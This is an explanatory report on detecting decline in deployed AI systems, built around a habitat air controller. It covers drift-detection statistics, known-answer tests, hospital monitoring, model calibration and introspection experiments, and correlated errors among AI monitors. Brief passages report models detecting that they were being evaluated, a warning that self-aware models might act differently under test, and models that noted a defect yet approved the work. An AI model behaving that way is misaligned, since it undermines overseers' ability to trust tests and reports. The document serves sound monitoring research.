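The engineers couldn't replace the chip, so they moved the program code it had held. No single free space elsewhere was large enough for all the code, so they divided it into pieces, stored these in different places, and corrected the references between them. On 18 April they sent the part that packages data about the spacecraft's own condition. A signal takes about 22.5 hours each way, and on 20 April they learned that the change had worked. By June all four of the instruments still in use were returning usable data.

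The repair relied on the older copy of the memory, which showed what should have been there. The habitat's engineers should therefore save copies of the whole running system as well as the weights. It also helped Voyager's team that the fault was obvious. If the chip had instead held a number used to convert instrument readings, for example, the spacecraft might have kept sending believable but wrong measurements.

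### Sensors that age

A sound model on a sound computer will still make bad decisions if its sensors give false readings. One common type of oxygen sensor works like a battery and consumes a metal electrode as it runs. As the metal runs out, the signal weakens and the sensor may read low. The controller then adds unneeded oxygen, which increases the risk of fire.

Many carbon dioxide sensors shine an infrared lamp through the air and measure how much light the gas absorbs. As the lamp dims with age, less light arrives, which a simple sensor registers as more carbon dioxide. To compensate, some sensors treat the lowest reading over the past week or so as fresh outdoor air, at about 400 parts per million, and shift their scale to match. This works in an office that empties at night, but in a sealed habitat the level might never fall below 2,000. The sensor would gradually come to report 2,000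 as 400, and a true level of 5,000 as about 3,400.

The controller would respond correctly to these figures. To discover the error, the residents would have to test the sensor with bottled gas of known composition.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Operators also change AI systems on purpose. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the versions of GPT-4 from March and June of that year. Among other tasks, they asked each version whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime and told it to think step by step. The March version answered 97.6% of the questions correctly, and the June version 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

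The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version usually called them prime too, while the June version usually didn't. On their reading, neither version could identify primes, and the update had only switched the usual answer from yes to no.

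Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the test to include as many non-primes as primes. The score fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A program that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this test, so the June version barely did better than that. This is stronger evidence of a real drop in performance, but it doesn't show that the model had lost an ability. The researchers attributed part of the fall to the June version following the step-by-step instruction less often, and different wording might have restored the better answers.

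Their programming test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, more of the June version's programs ran than the March version's. The difference between changed behaviour and lost ability matters to an engineer looking for a repair, but if the habitat's software had passed GPT-4's code straight to a pump, the pump would have stopped in either case.

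### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Sometimes only the equipment that runs the model changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September of that year.

| Start | What went wrong | Effect | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for texts of up to a million tokens | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | New routing from 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September |
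| 25 August | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes made very unlikely words likely | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Return to the old setting on 2 September |
| 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) | New code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out, certainly in Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly in two other models | Return to the old code on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

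The routing error became much worse after 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the affected period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

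An attempted repair exposed the compiler bug. The server picks each word of an answer from those the model rates most likely. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely word, and engineers added a workaround. They traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, corrected it the following August, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug, which affected a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The bug came and went depending on which calculations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

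Anthropic ran tests and tried new versions on small groups first. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final scores still looked normal. The results were also noisy, and each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users had been reporting problems since early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual complaints until late in the month. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public.

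### A forgetful Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes to Claude Code and two related products. The company found no fault in the models or the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. Users found the model less intelligent, and most kept the default even though they could change it. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

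The change that caused the forgetfulness came on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning, so that at each step the model can take into account why it made its previous choices. To save time and money, engineers set the program to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the program keep deleting it at every later turn of that session. Claude's weights had not changed, and it continued to work, but with less and less information about why it was doing what it was doing. It repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

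This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff, who were using the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions, where the engineers were looking. They took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. When they later gave the faulty code to two models for review, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6, one of the models it had affected, did not.

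On 16 April, after weeks of testing had found no harm, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic then ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the instructions one at a time, and found a 3% drop on one measure for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The company wrote both accounts itself, and neither includes a measurement of how much worse the answers became overall. But both describe the causes in specific terms, and the company admits mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered.

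### What the approval has to describe

A certificate that identified only Claude's weights would have remained accurate throughout all six of these problems. The habitat's certificate is no better if it consists of a checksum for the model. It also has to record:

- the make of the processor, its age, and the compiler and number format in use
- the standing instructions and every default setting, including how long the model may reason
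- the rules for what the system keeps, summarises and deletes from its memory
- the make of each sensor and the date of its last calibration

If any of these changes, the engineers are running a system that nobody has approved. Some changes are unavoidable, since chips fail and manufacturers stop making them. Engineers need to retest after each change, but Anthropic did test, and its experience suggests that these tests should differ from the usual ones. Engineers should test the exact version that will control the air, including after long idle periods and with debugging tools switched off. They should also introduce one change at a time, because when several overlap, as they did in both years, engineers can no longer trace the symptoms to a single cause.

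## Detecting decline from outside the system

Engineers can retest the habitat's controller after every change they know about. To catch a decline they haven't been told about, they have to monitor the controller while it works. Which method they choose depends on whether they can find out what the correct settings were.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose an engineer measures the air five times a day with a separate, freshly calibrated instrument, works out what the controller should have done, and marks its setting right or wrong. Each check gives one labelled case. The engineer can then apply the Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and three colleagues published in 2004. After every case it calculates

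s = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and raises an alarm when

p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

- n is the number of labelled cases so far.
- p is the share of them that the controller got wrong.
- s is the standard error of p, roughly how far luck alone would typically move it.
- p_min and s_min are the values of p and s at the point when p + s was lowest.

If that lowest point came after 1,000 cases with 50 mistakes, p_min is 0.05, s_min is about 0.0069, and the alarm level is about 0.071. If the error rate then doubles to 10%, p + s will typically reach the alarm level after about 400 more cases. If the lowest point came after 10,000 cases with the same 5% error rate, reaching the alarm level would typically take about 960 more cases, because the longer record of good performance keeps the average low. For a controller in its tenth year, engineers would do better to compare recent cases with older ones than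 to average over all of them.

The method can also raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran it at its usual settings on simulated data that never changed, and it raised an alarm in 80% of the runs. One likely reason is that a run of early cases without mistakes sets the alarm threshold too low. With a true error rate of 5%, there is a 21% chance that the first 30 cases contain no mistakes. If that happens, p_min and s_min are both zero, and the next mistake triggers the alarm.

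### How many labelled cases it takes

Small declines take a long time to confirm. If p₀ is the accuracy at approval and p₁ is the lower accuracy that engineers want to be able to detect, the number of cases they need is about

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting apparent rises as well as falls (a two-sided test). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, so engineers would still miss one in five. For a fall from 95% to 93%,

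n = (1.96 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.255)² / 0.02² ≈ 1,030

At five cases a day, that takes 206 days.

| What the engineers want to establish | Labelled cases | Time at five a day |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85% | 53 | 11 days |
| Accuracy has fallen from 95% to 93% | 1,030 | 206 days |
| The same fall, when the 95% is itself an estimate from an equally large sample | 2,210 new cases | 442 days |
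| Dangerous failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 with no failure | 16 years |
| Dangerous failures have doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | roughly 100,000 | 54 years |

If failures occur at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)^n, which drops below 5% once n reaches about 3/r. This is where the 30,000 comes from. The residents can't wait 16 years, so engineers have to stage the rare events. If they simulate 300 leaks and the controller handles every one, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of real leaks, provided the simulated ones resemble them.

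The formula also assumes that the engineers look at the results once, at the end. If they test for a fall every day, each look is another chance of a false alarm. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated checks. It keeps a running total C, which it updates after every case:

C ← max(0, C + x − k)

Here x is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct setting, and k lies between the acceptable and unacceptable error rates. With k at 0.06, C keeps falling back towards zero when the error rate is 5% but climbs by an average of 0.01 per case when it is 7%. An alarm sounds when C passes a chosen limit.

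*KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on clinical risk models. At one setting it detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. All 27 came from one of the three groups of simulated runs, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another, so an alarm limit that suits one set of patients may not suit the next. In a smaller trial, raising the limit eliminated false alarms but lengthened the average delay from 1.25 monitoring periods to 5.25, which may leave people relying on a degraded system for much longer.

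### Comparing new inputs with old ones

When nobody knows the correct settings, engineers can still check whether the inputs have changed. A common measure is the population stability index. It divides the readings into bands and compares the share in each band at approval (e) with the share now (a):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and Σ is the sum over the bands. The table shows a worked example in which the habitat has become more crowded.

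| Carbon dioxide reading | Share at approval (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 25% | 0.173 |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 0.029 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.286 |

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) gives 0.2 as the standard alarm level, while *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests 0.25. The value in this example exceeds both.

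A two-sample test instead estimates how likely two batches of readings would be to differ this much if they came from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the batches in the share of readings below any given level. A gap of 25 percentage points is significant at the 5% level with 100 readings in each batch, where the limit is about 19 points, but not with 50, where it is about 27. If each batch held a full day of readings taken every five seconds, the limit would be only 1.5 points, so trivial differences would trigger alarms. Readings taken seconds apart also resemble each other, which violates the test's assumption that they are independent.

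Singh measured how often such detectors raise false alarms, using census records to simulate 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. This is because chance alone produces an index of about (number of bands − 1) / (records per day), which is 0.18 for ten bands and 50 records. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and detected large shifts on up to 90% of the days when they were present. Maximum mean discrepancy, a third detector that compares all the features of the data at once, also raised few false alarms but detected almost none of the real shifts.

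False alarms become more likely when engineers monitor many inputs. Twenty independent sensors, each tested daily at the 5% level, give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm a day. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter by dividing the 5% among them. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms but made detection somewhat less sensitive. However, the detailed results in the same paper list identical false alarm counts with and without the correction.

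### Harmless alarms and silent failures

A change in the inputs does no harm if the model already handles the new mix well. If the controller's training included many crowded days, an index of 0.286 may require no action. In one of Oda's simulations, only the inputs changed, and retraining after the alarm used 2,000 labelled cases to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the controller keeps the carbon dioxide reading at 2,000 parts per million, and replacement sensors read 10% low. The controller will still hold the reading at 2,000, so anyone who monitors only its inputs will see no change, even though the true level is about 2,220. The fault might show up in the outputs, because the filters would run less than before.

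Oda's comparison shows the same weakness. An input-only detector never raised a false alarm on unchanged data, but it missed every change that affected only the relation between inputs and correct answers. Several detectors that track mistakes caught nearly all of these changes, but they also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. Oda's own method measures the two kinds of change separately and made no errors in the main benchmark, but Oda also designed that benchmark, which used simulated data. The method needs labelled cases to detect a changed relation, and delaying the labels by 1,000 cases delayed the alarm by the same amount.

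In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) replayed the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicted whether a patient would die within two weeks. Their best detector used maximum mean discrepancy, which had detected little in Singh's trial. It probably worked better here because they applied it to a model's outputs rather than the raw data. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ran two other blood tests, and the model then ranked patients with respiratory disease less accurately (AUC fell by 0.12). A technical upgrade may therefore matter less than a change in how often staff order a test.

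Detection also depended on the length of the comparison period. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a single period, but found one in April 2020 when they compared 14-day windows.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Some methods go further and estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases. One of them, importance weighting, takes the labelled cases from approval and gives more weight to those that resemble current conditions. Suppose the controller chose correctly in 98% of cases on quiet days and 90% on crowded days, and 80% of the test days were quiet. Its approval score was

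0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 90% = 96.4%

If only 40% of days are quiet now, the estimate becomes

0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 90% = 93.2%

The engineers have found a probable decline without labelling any new cases, but the calculation assumes that the controller still gets 90% right on crowded days. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that estimation methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed. If the new sensors read low, the estimate will stay at 93.2% however bad the settings become. Weighting also cannot help with conditions missing from the approval tests, because there are no old cases to weight more heavily.

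Other methods start from the probabilities a model attaches to its answers. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, warn that these are often too optimistic, especially when some kinds of case are much rarer than others. They correct the probabilities separately for each kind. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares the pattern of a detector's answers with the pattern of correct answers in its training data. Most of its estimates came within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse, but a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% could easily go unnoticed.

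Engineers can also use other models to detect decline. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, measure how much models disagree on new cases and compare that with their disagreement on held-out cases from before deployment. More disagreement on the new cases suggests that they are unfamiliar. But models trained on the same old data may all agree on an answer that is no longer correct. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) therefore combines the model's predictions with those of a separate general-purpose model, which is less likely to make the same errors. Without an independent measurement, even the general-purpose model could not detect that a sensor reads low.

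### Test cases with known answers

In a known-answer test, engineers send the working system a case whose correct answer they already know. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, does this with an AI system that looks for leukaemia cells remaining after treatment. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory runs a prepared file through the whole process, including the human review, at the start of each user's shift. Software then compares a checksum of the result with the one on record and alerts staff to any difference before they analyse a patient's sample.

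A single mismatch is enough to reveal a changed setting or a failed update, so this test doesn't need a thousand cases. It works only if the system gives identical output for identical input. A chatbot may word its answer differently each time, so engineers would have to score many answers and compare error rates. A fixed test file can miss faults that affect only other inputs, as with a Facebook processor core that failed on 1.1^53 but not on 1.1^52. It also can't show whether the world has changed, because the file stays the same.

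In the habitat, a simulated leak must not move the real valves. The engineers could send the controller's response to a recorder instead, but they would then have to test the link between the controller and the valves separately.

Leaked test cases make a system look better than it is. If a controller learns from its log every night and the test cases end up in the log, it can memorise them. Suppose 40 of 100 cases have leaked. A controller that gets all 40 right but only 80% of the unfamiliar cases will score 88%. An agent with frozen weights can have the same advantage if it keeps the answers in its notes. Engineers should keep test cases out of the log and the notes, and reserve some that the system has never seen.

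Outdated answers can cause a test to fail a correct controller and pass a faulty one. Suppose the engineers recorded their test cases with the old sensors and later adjusted the controller for replacements that read 10% low. The adjusted controller treats a recorded reading of 2,000 as 2,220 and filters more air than the old answer allows, so it fails. An unadjusted controller would pass, even though it would filter too little air in the habitat. The engineers need to review the answers whenever they change the sensors or the habitat changes. They should also run the old and new test sets side by side for a while, since a drop in score might only mean that the new cases are harder.

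### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of these problems, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, which included about 200 outside experts. The survey reports that the correct answers needed to check a system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable. Workshop participants doubted whether organisations had recorded a baseline to compare against, and wanted agreed limits on how far performance may move before somebody acts. They also found degradation hard to detect, and one asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Tracking performance over years also requires extra record-keeping.

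The report collects expert opinion, mainly about generative AI, so it doesn't show how common each problem is. It also notes that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Known-answer tests should therefore look like ordinary inputs and arrive by the same route.

Detectors are also difficult to compare on working systems because, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out, usually nobody knows when drift in real data began. Researchers therefore can't easily tell a false alarm from an early warning. To address this, the paper inserts artificial drift into real data.

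### Monitors at work in a hospital

Between May and November 2024, Seheult and colleagues used several monitors alongside the daily test to follow 874 samples at the Mayo leukaemia laboratory, producing a rare side-by-side record from a live system.

| Monitor | What it needs | What it found in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift score | Cell measurements only | 26 alerts, none of which amounted to drift under the laboratory's rule |
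| Record of human corrections | A technologist's review of every sample | 13 positive samples that the model had missed |
| Random re-reading | A second review of 84 samples reported as negative | 1 missed positive |

The laboratory declares drift only if at least five samples on one day deviate in the same direction. By that rule, all 26 alerts would have been false alarms about drift. They were still useful, because 17 came from patients with far more cancer cells than most of the training samples, and the others came from different cancers or unusual cells. An alert on a single sample can be a good reason to check that sample, even if it is weak evidence about the model's overall condition.

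People found the 13 missed samples because they checked every result. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that people no longer provide correct answers for comparison when an AI system reports alone, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays. The habitat's controller also works alone, so its engineers would need to check a random selection of its settings.

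Random re-reading has limits, however. The Mayo laboratory chose a sample size of 84 so that finding no more than one error would give 95% confidence that at least 95% of its negative reports were right. That standard would still allow about 22 missed cases among the 444 negatives expected every six months. Because no drift occurred, the study also can't show which monitor would have detected a decline first.

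Much simpler monitoring can also find serious faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 AI programs in Mayo's radiology department, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly counts showed that two of them had stopped running, one because somebody had changed the label on a type of scan and the other because a change to the computer systems had cut off the supply of images. Another alert, about unusually heavy use of a program, was caused by a new user who was clicking on the wrong results.

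A third program, which outlines arteries, kept failing on some scans. Each failure looked like a separate problem until the annual review, when the team compared them and found that many involved very large or finely sliced images from new scanners. The specialists' work typically took 44 minutes without the program's outline and 19 minutes with it.

The habitat's engineers could begin the same way, by counting how many readings reach the controller each hour and how many settings reach the valves. They can do this without knowing the correct answers, and the counts would reveal a dead sensor or a broken connection long before the engineers had collected 1,030 labelled cases.

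## Whether a degraded system can recognise its own decline

The habitat controller's report that it still works properly is weak evidence, because the report depends on the same weights, chips and sensors that the residents are worried about. If these have deteriorated, the controller's ability to assess itself may have deteriorated too. Residents may still be tempted to ask the controller because outside tests take labelled cases and staff time.

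### Patients who do not know they are ill

People can have a similar problem, called anosognosia, in which they are unaware of their own impairment. According to *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer’s disease*, Joseph Babinski introduced the term more than a century ago for patients with right-sided brain damage who were unaware of their movement problems. Anosognosia occurs in up to 81% of people with Alzheimer's disease, as *Cognitive anosognosia and behavioral changes in probable Alzheimer's disease patients* reports, and it typically delays their diagnosis.

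*The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) reviews one explanation for why patients may not recognise their own decline. A patient whose memory no longer stores recent failures may keep relying on an old picture of what they can do. A frozen language model is in a similar position, because training fixed most of what it can output about its own abilities, and a chip failure doesn't update that.

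The comparison with anosognosia is limited because the condition comes from damage to a working ability to monitor oneself, which language models probably never developed (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, *Anosognosia in LLMs*, 2026). Doctors can measure anosognosia by comparing a patient's account with a relative's, but engineers have a better option because they can run an intact copy of the model beside the suspect one.

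### Faults that a system can report reliably

Some self-checks are trustworthy because they don't depend on the model's judgement. A small program can compare the checksum of the weights with the one on the approval certificate. Another can raise an alarm when two oxygen sensors disagree, even if it can't tell which one is wrong. Other faults affect both the controller's work and its assessment of that work.

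| Fault in the habitat | Can the system report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The stored weights have changed | Yes | The approved checksum provides an outside reference |
| One of two oxygen sensors fails | Usually | The readings no longer agree |
| All the new sensors read 10% low | No | The readings agree with each other |
| A summary has dropped the crew's rule | No | Nothing in the context shows that a rule is missing |
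| Nightly learning has damaged the weights | Unreliably | The same weights produce the settings and the confidence in them |
| Conditions differ from the training data | Sometimes | Confidence may fall, but often by too little |

A system may record a fault and still not act on it. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes language models that stated in their own words that the work had a defect, then approved it. The paper compares this with anosodiaphoria, in which patients acknowledge an impairment but show no concern about it. The residents should therefore read the controller's log as well as its overall verdict.

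### Confidence under changed conditions

Many models attach a confidence to each answer. As with the hospital models' predicted risks, good calibration means that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

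Suppose the controller chooses 80 settings with 90% confidence and 20 with 60%. If 72 of the first group and 12 of the second are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. After the population grows, the confidences stay the same, but only 60 of the first group (75%) and 9 of the second (45%) are right. The ECE is now 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.15.

A controller that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every setting it chooses has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which settings are wrong. Engineers also can't calculate the ECE without the correct answers, so they still need outside checks.

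In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), the classic study of calibration under changed conditions, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers and tested them on pictures blurred or otherwise distorted in 16 ways, at five strengths each. As the distortion grew, the classifiers became less accurate and their confidence became less reliable. One common remedy, adjusting a model's confidence to match its accuracy on a set of ordinary pictures, worked well on similar pictures but failed under strong distortion. With most methods, classifiers trained on handwritten digits still produced high confidence when shown pictures from a completely different collection.

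Groups of separately trained networks performed best, and a group of five gave most of the benefit. The networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so averaging their outputs lowers confidence on those inputs.

### How well language models judge their answers

Recent language models vary widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six companies to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave ratings of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried in other material.

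*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models did better than the human tester, so good calibration is possible on questions like these.

On very hard problems, a model can greatly overestimate its chance of success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to resolve 87 open mathematical conjectures. It gave itself an average 62% chance of success but resolved only about 10% of them. Its ratings still helped somewhat to distinguish the conjectures it resolved from those it didn't, with an AUC of 0.71, where random guessing would score 0.5. An engineer could use such ratings to decide which of the controller's settings to check first, but not to estimate how many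 are wrong.

### Models with damaged weights

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight open models by adding noise, deleting weights, removing layers or compressing them. The damaged models still gave fluent answers in the requested form, and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. They tended to lose facts with rare answers before those with common answers, so casual conversation with a damaged model might reveal little of the damage.

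Wang and Bagci also tested three warning signs that require no correct answers, such as how often a model breaks a required format. None reliably predicted how much ability a model had lost. When tested on a model they hadn't used to fit it, each sign explained at most 38% of the variation. Tests with known answers worked better. From results on four tasks and a profile of which abilities fail first, they predicted accuracy on twelve other tasks with a typical error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 20 when they assumed that every ability declined equally. Their claims cover only short answers.

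Izawa and colleagues damaged four models by quantizing them, which saves memory but makes the weights less precise. They reduced each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4, then asked the models directly whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights had. The 8-bit versions gave nearly the same answers as the originals. The 4-bit versions sometimes answered differently, but not consistently. Showing the models their own text didn't help, although watching a video of themselves can restore awareness in some patients with anosognosia.

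The information was nevertheless present inside the models. A simple statistical classifier identified the version with nearly 100% accuracy from their internal states, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Its accuracy was just under 40% when it was given only the text, compared with 33% for guessing.

Izawa and colleagues then trained a small add-on that let the models report their own number of bits, and accuracy reached 100%. But when they compressed the models with methods absent from the training, the 8-bit versions always reported 16 bits. A self-monitor trained on known faults may therefore report no fault when a new kind occurs. The researchers also warn that a model that can detect its own condition might behave differently during tests.

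Inspecting a file is a different task from noticing one's own damage. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights repaired a damaged copy of itself. It replaced the huge random numbers in the damaged rows with much smaller ones, but didn't restore any of the original values. The habitat's engineers don't need such repairs if they have kept the approved file.

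### Noticing a planted disturbance

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can detect changes in their internal states while they run. He recorded the internal state that a word such as "bread" produces in a Claude model and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's internal state during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

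Several groups have repeated the experiment with open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used Gemma 3 27B and also weakened the model's trained tendency to refuse requests. That training may teach the model to deny having internal states. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gave a Qwen model a document explaining how such detection could work. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text.

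| Model and test | Reported a disturbance when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, told about injections | About 20%, counting only correctly named concepts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked only if anything was unusual | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals weakened | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before training as an assistant | About 40% | 42.3% |
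| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, no explanation | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 0% |

Both columns matter, because a model that says "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection has detected nothing. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made a small Llama model more likely to say "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such effect.

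A disturbance from faulty hardware would probably look more like random numbers than a concept like "bread", and models were worse at noticing random disturbances. Opus 4.1 noticed strong random disturbances in 9 of 100 trials, and Qwen3-VL-8B reported 9% of them.

Models are also poor at identifying what has gone wrong. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models often detected that something was odd but could not identify it, and wrongly answered with common words such as "apple". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got similar detection rates when they falsely told the Qwen model that they had changed its weights. The wording of the question also had unpredictable effects, as the document that helped the Qwen model cut a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

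*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites a model specially trained to detect injections, which caught 95.5% of them with no false alarms. The paper discusses whether such detection is introspection or just sensitivity to irregularity. An alarm for irregularity would be useful to the habitat's engineers either way, provided it also works on faults absent from its training.

### Would a second AI solve the problem?

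Suppose two AI monitors watch the controller and each misses 10% of its faults. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults get past both. But if 30% of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a bad sensor that feeds both the same reading, 3% of faults get past both for that reason. Each monitor misses another 7% independently, and these misses coincide for 0.07² ≈ 0.5% of faults. In total, about 3.5% of faults get past both monitors.

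With q for each monitor's miss rate and β for the share of misses with a common cause,

joint miss rate ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Faults missed by two monitors | Faults missed by three monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

At 30%, adding a third monitor with the same weakness barely helps, because all three would still miss the same 3%. Removing the common cause would help much more.

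The 30% is only an assumption, but language models do share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

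These percentages can't replace β in the formula, because they describe only cases in which both models were wrong. On the first leaderboard, an alarm that sounds when two models disagree would have stayed silent in 60% of those cases. A model that grades another model has the same weakness, and Kim and colleagues found that such graders overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Voting doesn't solve this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

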